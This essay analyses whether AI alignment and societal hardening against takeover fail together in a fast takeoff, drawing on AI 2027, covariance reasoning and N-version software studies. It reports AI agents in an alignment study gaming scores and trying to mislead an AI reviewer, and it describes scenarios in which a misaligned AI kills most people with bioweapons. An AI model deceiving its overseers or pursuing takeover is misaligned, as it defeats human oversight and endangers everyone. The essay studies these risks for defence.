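# Do AI alignment and societal hardening fail together in a fast takeoff?

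## What are alignment, hardening and fast takeoff, and why might both defences fail together?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will. Two kinds of work could make it less likely. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, so that they do not try to take power. Societal hardening means changes outside the AI system, such as secure software, biodefence and robust institutions, that make an attempted takeover harder or less damaging. Anyone unsure whether alignment will succeed has a reason to work on hardening too. But a fast takeoff, which is a very rapid jump in AI capability, could overwhelm both, and hardening would then fail in the circumstances it was built for.

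### What the two defences look like

Both defences appear in the argument over *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025. The better of its two endings depends on alignment work. The United States slows its AI progress at a critical moment so that humans can read the leading system's internal reasoning and check its goals. In the worse ending, the leading developer wrongly thinks it has solved alignment. By mid-2030 the AI has released a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. It then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours.

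In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes hardening against such an attack. He would fit buildings with air filters, better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, which he thinks might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. He adds a factor of three for tests that tell people within hours whether they are infected, and 1.5 for a modest boost to the immune system. Multiplied together, his rough guesses give an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles from spreading.

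Passive hardening, such as the filters, is protection that people install beforehand and that works without anyone detecting or responding to an attack. The tests are part of adaptive hardening, which depends on people or AI noticing a threat and responding in time. A faster attack leaves less time to respond, but filters that are already running stay in place. A fast run-up to the attack can still leave too little time to install them.

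### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by where they act in a five-step chain leading to harm from AI: someone develops a capability, it spreads, it is used harmfully, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Interventions at the first two steps change the AI system or people's access to it. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, means intervening at the later steps, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

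Suppose that a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secret designs and sell them abroad. The company can avoid the harmful use by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find. It can defend against the initial harm by training staff to spot such emails and by restricting sensitive files to a few people. If the theft succeeds anyway, false documents planted among the real ones offer a partial remedy, because the buyer cannot tell which designs work. Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to larger threats:

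| Where the measure acts | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Agreements between states to track and prosecute attackers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions |
| Defend against the initial harm | AI tools that find and patch software flaws | Human approval for certain decisions, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
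| Remedy the damage | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Removing harmful AI systems from positions of power |

The table describes a slow loss of control, in which institutions hand over one decision after another because the AI seems more efficient, and nobody needs to intend any harm. The scheme needs some care when applied to a sudden takeover. Remedy requires somebody who can still act after the initial harm, and under lasting AI control nobody could, so remedy is possible only if the takeover attempt partly fails. Avoidance includes deterrence, because a defence that makes an attack likely to fail may persuade a calculating attacker not to begin. The scheme also overlaps with alignment, since Bernardi and colleagues list research on making AI systems act as people wish among their examples of "defence".

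Adaptation of this sort has worked before, though slowly. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's plain-language account of the framework, gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks partly to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. By 1970, cars had been in use for more than half a century.

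### Takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as human experts to AI far more capable than them. In current debates about AI takeover, a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, and a slow one lasts several years or more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this vocabulary, used different ranges. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists them as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. A ten-month takeoff is therefore fast by the current definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

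His model of the process is a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. The system then improves faster and faster unless recalcitrance rises to match. The guide's author was unconvinced by this argument, and a commenter on it points out that effort increases on all sorts of projects without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world.

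*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, in the essay series Situational Awareness, forecasts that automated AI researchers could produce a fast takeoff by compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. The gain would be equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in computing power.

Speed matters to a takeover largely because it can put one system far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom calls a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages that permits "complete world domination". Historical examples are contentious. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), one reader proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have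 crippled it.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget producing a modest fraction of world output. He still agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. However, a fast takeoff would not necessarily give one developer a decisive advantage, since several could go through it at nearly the same time.

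### The case for holding both defences

An AI takeover requires both alignment and hardening to fail. Alignment fails if an AI system tries to take power, and hardening fails if the attempt succeeds. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies the same reasoning to catastrophes in general. Humanity can prevent a catastrophe from starting, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough to survive it, and extinction is most likely where all three layers are weak.

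Suppose alignment fails with a probability of one in five and hardening with a probability of one in two. If the failures are independent, the chance of takeover is one in ten. The encyclopaedia entry *Defense in depth* notes that when risks multiply like this, halving the chance that a threat gets past any one layer halves the total risk, so a funder can look for the layer that is cheapest to improve. If the two defences tend to fail together, though, the chance of takeover is higher than one in ten, and the second layer protects less than the multiplication suggests.

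### The objection, in three claims

The case against diversifying starts from this correlation and contains three claims that people often treat as one. A "world" here is one way the future might go, with its own takeoff speed and chance of each defence failing.

1. Both defences are likelier to fail in worlds with a fast takeoff.
2. Extra hardening has almost no effect in the worlds where alignment fails.
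3. A portfolio that mixes alignment and hardening therefore gains little over one that concentrates on alignment.

The first claim is intuitive, because a fast takeoff leaves developers less time to find and correct a misaligned system and society less time to adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the second problem with a thought experiment in which the technological change of 1925–2025 arrives on schedule, but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Similarly, technology can accelerate tenfold while human thought and institutions keep much the same pace. A summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quotes his starker version, in which "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and the outcome depends entirely on preparations already in place.

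Claim 2 does not follow, as an invented example shows. In it, fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and the two defences fail independently within each scenario.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment fails | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that hardening fails | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of takeover | 72% | 3% |
| Chance of takeover if extra hardening cuts its failure rate by 5 points | 68% | 2.5% |

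Claim 1 is true in this example, since both defences do far worse when takeoff is fast. Yet the extra hardening reduces risk by four percentage points in the fast world and by only half a point in the slow one. It helps more in the fast world because alignment usually fails there, so there is more likely to be a takeover attempt for hardening to stop. Averaged over the two worlds, the risk falls by 2.25 points.

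If hardening's failure rate in the fast world stays at 90% however much anyone spends on it, the average benefit shrinks to a quarter of a point. The failure rates before the extra spending and the correlation between them are unchanged. The only difference is in the marginal effect, which is how much one more unit of effort lowers the risk in a given world. Hardening might also fail half the time at either takeoff speed, so that there is no correlation, and extra effort might still achieve nothing in the fast world.

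This is also why claim 3 needs claim 2. The benefit of extra hardening in any world is the chance that alignment fails there multiplied by the drop in hardening's failure rate. If alignment failure remains a serious possibility, the total benefit can be small only if the drop is small wherever alignment is likely to fail, as claim 2 asserts. Someone could still prefer to spend only on alignment because the same money would reduce risk more than if spent on hardening, but that argument is about cost-effectiveness and would need its own evidence.

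Claim 2 doesn't follow from claim 1, but the inference is understandable because both can be true together. If hardening fails in fast worlds because the attacker is overwhelmingly stronger, a small improvement will make almost no difference. But if a defence fails nine times in ten because it narrowly loses most of its contests, a small improvement may change the outcome. We can't tell these cases apart from the failure rate alone.

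### A contest or a sudden defeat

People who expect a contest think that defenders could win, or at least hold out long enough for the attacker to suffer serious losses. Buterin, for example, argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, so a high chance of failing even partly would deter it from starting a biological war against humanity. He does not promise that humanity would win such a war cleanly.

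Others expect a single, total defeat. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, makes the main argument for this view in a reply under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any humans had planned for. This comes close to claim 2, since each added defence would block a route the attacker did not need. Kokotajlo also thinks humanity's position would be grim by then, but he allows that the outcome might look more like a messy war than the clean strike in his scenario.

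Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems with only roughly human skills could defeat humanity. It estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If the copies coordinated against humanity, dividing them among many companies and governments would not create a balance of power.

Some outcomes fit neither picture. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes an AI that acts too early and causes hundreds of millions of deaths but cannot dominate the world. Hardening might matter a great deal against such an AI. At the other extreme, Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else comes close to keeping up. He and the pessimists therefore disagree partly about how likely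 such a lead is and whether policy can prevent it.

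## How much protection do two defences give when they tend to fail together?

Two defences that tend to fail together usually still protect more than either would alone. But they protect less than independent defences would, by an amount that depends on how closely their failure rates rise and fall together from one world to another. A short formula calculates this loss exactly from the failure rates. Software engineers arrived at the same formula in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs safer by having several teams each write a separate version.

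### The formula for joint failure

Begin with a list of every possible world. World *w* has probability *p(w)*, and the probabilities add up to one. In that world, alignment fails with chance *a(w)*, and *h(w)* is the chance that hardening would fail to stop a takeover attempt. Assume for now that the two failures are independent within any one world, so that learning of one would not change the odds of the other. The chance of takeover in world *w* is then *a(w) × h(w)*. Weighting each world by its probability and adding up gives the total:

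*risk = Σ p(w) × a(w) × h(w)*

The sign Σ means "add up over all worlds". Someone who ignored the differences between worlds would instead work out the average failure rate of each defence, written E[a] and E[h], and multiply the two. That answer is usually wrong, and the error is equal to the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same worlds:

*Cov(a, h) = Σ p(w) × (a(w) − E[a]) × (h(w) − E[h])*

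A world adds to the covariance if both failure rates are above average there, or both below. It subtracts if one is above and the other below. Multiplying out the brackets gives the true risk plus three further terms, which combine into −E[a] × E[h]. Rearranging:

*risk = E[a] × E[h] + Cov(a, h)*

The first term is the risk of both defences failing if their failures were independent. The second is positive whenever a common cause, such as a fast takeoff, weakens both defences in the same scenarios.

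### Two worlds, worked through

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show the formula at work.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Chance that alignment fails | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Chance that hardening fails | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.565 |
| Chance that both fail | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.227 |

Multiplying the two averages gives a risk of 0.181. The true risk is 0.227, and the difference of 0.046 is the covariance. With no hardening, every takeover attempt would succeed and the risk would be 0.32. Hardening therefore removes 29% of the risk. It would remove 43.5% if the two defences failed independently, so a planner who multiplied the averages would overestimate the protection by half.

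The reason is that an alignment failure is evidence that we are in the fast world. That world initially has a probability of 30%, but it makes up 56% of the futures in which alignment fails, because alignment fails much more often there. Hardening is therefore needed mostly in the world where it does badly, and it fails in 71% of the futures where alignment has failed, compared with 56.5% of all futures. To value hardening, a forecaster needs the probability that it fails *given that alignment has failed*, which separate surveys of the two defences could not supply.

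The correlation coefficient between the two failures is about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most people would call that weak, yet it reduces the expected value of hardening by a third. Three quarters of the remaining risk lies in the fast world, even though that world is less likely. These figures don't show whether more effort could reduce the risk there, which also matters when dividing effort between the defences.

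### From no protection to more than independence predicts

The same average failure rates can go with very different levels of protection. In each row below, the average chance of failure is 0.32 for alignment and 0.565 for hardening.

| How the failures are related | Hardening fails, slow world | Hardening fails, fast world | Takeover risk | Risk removed by hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening fails whenever alignment does | – | – | 0.32 | 0% |
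| Both do worse in the fast world | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.227 | 29% |
| Hardening does equally well in both | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.181 | 43.5% |
| Hardening does better in the fast world | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.143 | 55% |

The top row shows the limit of positive correlation. Hardening would still hold in 43.5% of futures, but only in those where no AI tries to take over, so it would add no protection. The row has no entries for the separate worlds because it breaks the assumption that the two defences fail independently within each world. Alignment sometimes fails even in the slow world, and hardening would have to fail every time it did. The original example lies about a third of the way from independence to this limit.

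In the bottom row the covariance is negative, so the two defences protect better together than they would if their failures were independent. A defence might follow this pattern if it weakened over time, as rules might if a patient AI had years to lobby against them. Since the failure probabilities, 0.32 and 0.565, add up to less than one, it is possible in principle that the two failures never coincide, in which case the risk would be zero.

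Takeoff speed may not be the only common cause of failure. Suppose the government in the fast world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If it is competent, alignment fails with probability 0.4 and hardening with probability 0.9. If it is incompetent, those probabilities rise to 0.8 and 1. The average failure probabilities for the fast world are the same as before, but the total risk rises from 0.227 to 0.230. The increase is small because hardening in the fast world already fails nearly every time and can hardly get worse. An overlooked common cause could add more risk if hardening worked about half the time.

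### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers hoped that N-version programming would make software more reliable. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions on every input and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority of them will almost never be wrong at once.

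Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was unsafe even if the teams are perfectly isolated. They considered all the programmers who might write a given program, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose versions would fail on input *x*. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. Two versions picked at random both fail on *x* with chance θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is:

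*E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)*

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is the covariance of difficulty with itself, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. The formula becomes the takeover formula for two defences whose failure rates match in each world if inputs are replaced with worlds, and difficulty with the chance that a defence fails.

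Eckhardt and Lee used two coins as an analogy. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the same randomly chosen condition applies to both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 expected if they were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

The gap can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) constructed a case with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together about three times in 100,000 uses. They actually do so 370 times, because almost all the failures occur on the same two hard inputs, so adding the second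 program removes only about a third of the risk.

Adding more versions of a program reduces failures more slowly when the versions tend to fail on the same inputs than when they fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered hypothetical programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 uses, and calculated how many versions a voting system would need to fail less than once in a billion. It would need five if the programs failed independently, but seventeen if the inputs varied modestly in difficulty, with even the hardest causing only a tenth of the programs to fail. If more than half of all programs fail on some inputs, there is a limit below which adding versions cannot reduce the system's failure rate.

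Layers of hardening behave similarly. Suppose society has five layers in the invented two-world example, each with the failure rates given there, and takeover requires all five to fail. Simple multiplication gives a risk of 0.018, but the true figure is 0.141, nearly eight times as high. The five layers almost eliminate the risk in the slow world, but in the fast world they all fail together 77% of the time. Adding more copies of a defence that a fast takeoff defeats would therefore give little extra protection. A new layer is more useful if it works where the others fail.

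### When the two methods differ

Alignment and hardening are different tasks, so the result that fits them best is from Littlewood and Miller (1989), *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which lets the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function. The chance of joint failure is the product of the two functions' averages plus their covariance, which is the same as the takeover formula. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so if the inputs that defeat one method are easy for the other, the two can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

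Some positive dependence between the failures of two programs is almost inevitable when they are written by the same method, but for different methods it has to be argued from the particular case. Alignment and hardening are different methods, so no general theorem about layered defences shows that they fail in the same worlds. That claim needs an argument about how fast takeoffs affect each of them.

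It would be rash to count on a negative covariance, however. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming one in a real application, and thought it might prove to be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". Calculations from experimental data had produced one positive correlation and one negative, and the negative one came from a rather contrived comparison. Littlewood and colleagues did expect different methods to have at least somewhat different difficulties, which makes a pair of programs built by different methods better than a pair built by the same method, if the individual programs are equally reliable.

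That last condition matters because a second method may fail on quite different inputs from the first and still be so unreliable that a second program written by the first method would have been better. The two-world example shows why low covariance is a poor goal in itself. If hardening failed 95% of the time in the slow world as well as the fast one, the covariance would fall to zero, but the risk would rise from 0.227 to 0.304.

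By the same logic, a second alignment technique might protect better than hardening, if it were reliable enough and did not share too many weaknesses with the first. How well alignment holds up in a fast takeoff depends partly on how many weaknesses its techniques share.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Theory could show that separately written programs ought to fail together, but not by how much. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test. Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote a simple anti-missile program that had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to improve, and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

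Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for every program, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

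Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which at least two programs failed. The observed number was 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

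The shared mistakes were subtle. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may catch mistakes unique to one programmer more easily than mistakes many programmers make. If so, the faults that remain after careful testing can be mostly shared ones.

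Having three versions of a program vote still reduced failures, but by far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. A single version failed on average 700 times in a million, while three versions voting together failed about 40 times in a million. With independent failures, the three-version systems would have failed about once in a million, given the programs' individual failure rates. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

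### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They objected that the programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that the task was small, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited their own study, in which two-person teams worked from a 64-page specification and only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 found before acceptance.

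Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also argued that the longer specification prescribed much of the design and so left the teams less room to differ. Their most important point was that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for such shared failures. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, ran the test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

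In a takeover, too, alignment and hardening can fail together without sharing a flaw. Training might go wrong because developers are rushing, and hospitals might lack backup power because nobody had time to install it. A single fast takeoff could expose both mistakes.

The objection to student programmers was harder to dismiss, and Knight and Leveson conceded that professionals might produce different results. They claimed only that failures were not independent for their particular problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) replicated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the original specification to AI systems that write and test software. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected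 if failures were independent.

Using different programming languages did almost nothing to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Shape of Code counts 424 to 426 coincident failures within each language, so nearly all of the 429 inputs must have caused at least two programs in every language to fail. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group of three, and about two thirds of the possible groups had no failures. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity behind the shared failures in their experiment.

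### An attacker looks for the shared hole

Engineers could measure the dependence between programs by running them a million times. Even so, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare. Nobody can run a takeover attempt even once as a fair test of society's defences, so estimates of the covariance between alignment and hardening have to rest on arguments about mechanisms and will stay rough.

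More fundamentally, the software tests came at random, whereas an AI attempting takeover would choose its method. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that probabilistic reasoning remains valid for security and that some basic insights from reliability carry over. But the probabilities have to describe an attacker's choices. In the five-input case, two random programs fail together on 0.37% of ordinary uses. An attacker who knew which input was hardest, but had never seen the two programs, could submit that input and defeat both 49% of the time. An attacker who could examine both programs would succeed whenever they shared any failing input, which is 58% of the time.

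The attacker affects the failure rate within each world but does not choose the takeoff speed, so the comparison between slow and fast worlds still stands. An estimate of *h(w)* should therefore reflect the best route of attack the AI is likely to find, not how well society copes with an average accident. Backup power that gets hospitals through most storms may offer little protection from an attacker who can disable the grid and the generators on the same day.

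Those who favour many imperfect layers reply that the attacker would not know every defence in place, and could not easily find out without setting off an alarm. Its plan may therefore run into a defence it didn't know about. So a defender need not assume that all the layers will fail together, even against a very capable opponent.

How much concealment helps depends on what stays hidden. In the five-input case, concealing the two programs lowers the attacker's success rate only from 58% to 49%, because the weak spot is typical of such programs and the attacker can guess it. Concealment would help much more if the attacker could not tell which inputs were hard. An AI developer can keep its monitoring methods private, and perhaps vary them, but much of societal hardening, such as building codes, vaccine stockpiles and software updates, is hard to hide from an AI that reads widely. Hiding these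 measures would also make them less likely to deter an attack.

Layering has a second advantage if some of the layers limit the AI itself, for example by restricting its computing power. Such a limit makes every other defence harder for the AI to defeat. Suppose it lowered both fast-world failure rates in the two-world example, from 0.6 to 0.5 for alignment and from 0.95 to 0.8 for hardening. The total risk would fall from 0.227 to 0.176. This benefit depends on the limit holding during a fast takeoff, when developers would have the least time to check it.

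## Is alignment more likely to fail when takeoff is fast?

Alignment is probably more likely to fail in a fast takeoff. How much more likely depends on whether safety research speeds up along with AI capabilities and whether those capabilities arrive in sudden jumps. If the gap between alignment's failure rates in the two-world example shrank from 40 points to 20, the covariance between alignment and hardening would halve.

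A fast takeoff could harm alignment in several ways. Developers would have fewer chances to find and fix faults. They might have to rely on human or AI overseers that are much weaker than the systems in training, and methods that worked on one generation of systems might fail on the next. Visible failures might come too late to alarm anyone, and competitors might be racing too hard to stop.

### Fewer rounds of repair

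Developers make AI systems safer largely by testing them, finding faults and retraining, so a faster takeoff could leave more faults unfixed. As an invented example, suppose each round takes three months and removes 20% of the remaining faults. A six-month takeoff has room for two rounds, which would leave 64% of the faults (0.8²). A five-year takeoff has room for twenty, which would leave about 1% (0.8²⁰).

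The chance that alignment fails depends on both these percentages and how many serious faults the system had to begin with. Suppose a single surviving fault is enough to cause failure, and each fault survives independently of the others.

| Serious faults at the start | Chance that at least one survives a six-month takeoff | Chance that at least one survives a five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1% |
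| 10 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Takeoff speed matters a great deal if there are ten serious faults, but with a thousand, alignment fails at either speed because even five years is too short to fix them all. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard therefore has less reason to expect its failures to cluster in fast takeoffs.

The example also assumes that every month is equally useful. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 reconstruction of the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, argues that a month during takeoff is worth more to safety researchers than a month before it, because they can then experiment on very powerful systems. One commenter guessed that it was worth ten times as much. If so, a fast takeoff removes the most useful months, and earlier preparation can only partly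 replace them.

### If AI speeds up the repairs

If automated AI researchers drive a fast takeoff, they could also work on safety. Suppose they make safety work ten times faster. Each round then takes about nine days, so developers can complete twenty rounds in a six-month takeoff, and about 1% of the faults remain, just as in the five-year takeoff. The shorter time no longer matters, because developers complete as many rounds for each step in capability as in the slow case.

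This result is sensitive to any part of the work that stays slow.

| Safety work during a six-month takeoff | Rounds completed | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| No faster than before | 2 | 64% |
| Three times as fast | 6 | 26% |
| Ten times as fast, except for one month in each round | 5 | 33% |
| Ten times as fast throughout | 20 | 1% |

In the third case, developers might spend the remaining month on long experiments or human review. Even if the rest of each round took no time, that month would limit them to six rounds.

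### What automated researchers have achieved

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can already do some of this repair work. They built the agents from Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers held posts or fellowships. They studied ten alignment failures, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (deferring to a user's stated beliefs instead of sticking to the truth).

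Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method counted only if it did not significantly lower the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

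To check that the agents were not just learning to pass particular tests, Chen and colleagues held back one benchmark for each failure. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, these methods did better than no treatment in almost every case.

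For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They covered seven of the ten failures. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. However, the comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' final score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck.

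The experiment closest to a takeoff used one model to improve the alignment of a slightly stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 assembled training data that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%. The released version, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The result is encouraging for small capability gaps between generations but provides little evidence about large ones.

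A round of repair already takes only hours for some faults that people have identified and know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a system works for days at a time, and that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability. Such failures would take time to fix that nobody could shorten, like the month described earlier. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a takeoff would very likely involve.

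The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight attempts they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. However, they point out that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, which a more determined system might do.

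### Errors that more rounds would not remove

Automated researchers might produce false reassurance even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI capabilities are easier to improve than alignment because they are easier to measure. A developer can test a model on a benchmark, change the training and test it again. But nobody can safely give a dangerous system the chance to take over to see whether it tries, so alignment researchers have to interpret indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.

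Human judgement on such matters is often wrong. If developers train automated researchers to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also worry about how people combine the evidence. Ten papers that each suggest the next system is safe may look overwhelming together, but if they all assume the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they are all wrong at once. Treating the papers as independent is the same mistake as multiplying the average failure rates of alignment and hardening to estimate the chance that both fail.

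More rounds of the same tests would not find these errors. If the tests cannot detect 10% of the faults, twenty rounds leave 11% of all faults, instead of the 1% that would remain if the tests could detect every fault. A slow takeoff gives people longer to notice that the tests are poor. In a fast takeoff, they would probably depend more on automated research and have less time to check it. Undetected errors could therefore be more common in a fast takeoff, even if the AI researchers completed as many rounds as in a slow one.

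### Weak overseers and sudden jumps

The usual plan for automated alignment is to let each generation of AI help align the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that the capability gap between generations stays small enough for the older system to do the necessary research. Speed alone need not defeat this plan, since a six-month takeoff might pass through ten modest generations, while even a five-year takeoff might include one enormous leap. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly argues for continuous progress, even when takeoff is fairly fast.

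Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They marked each pair as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unclear by reasoning from the existing literature, without running experiments. One condition was "extreme or discontinuous AI capability development", which covers both very capable systems and very rapid or sudden progress.

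| Technique | How it works | Vulnerable to extreme or sudden growth? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they like | Yes | People cannot judge work far beyond their own ability |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI rates outputs using written principles | Yes | After a jump, the rater may be much weaker than the system it rates |
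| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system, which may then outperform it | Yes | After a jump, one generation may be unable to guide the next |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Yes | At some level of ability, the judge can no longer follow the argument |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | No | The method works on the patterns that drive behaviour, however able the system |
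| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AIs, and training combines their skills in a stronger one | No | The person's choices govern which skills the AI learns |
| Scientist AI | An AI explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Unclear | Goals may emerge anyway, or a very capable system may cause harm without them |

Four of the seven techniques are vulnerable by these marks. The count is five going by the text, where Dung and Mai conclude that this condition *is* a failure mode for Scientist AI. This inconsistency appears in both their 2025 preprint and the published paper.

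Only AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail because of a jump between generations. Human feedback and debate fail once systems are sufficiently capable, which would eventually happen in a slow takeoff too. Dung and Mai say that the speed of progress is not especially relevant to human feedback. A slow takeoff would still help by giving developers longer to find a replacement, but this link with speed is weaker than the four marks suggest.

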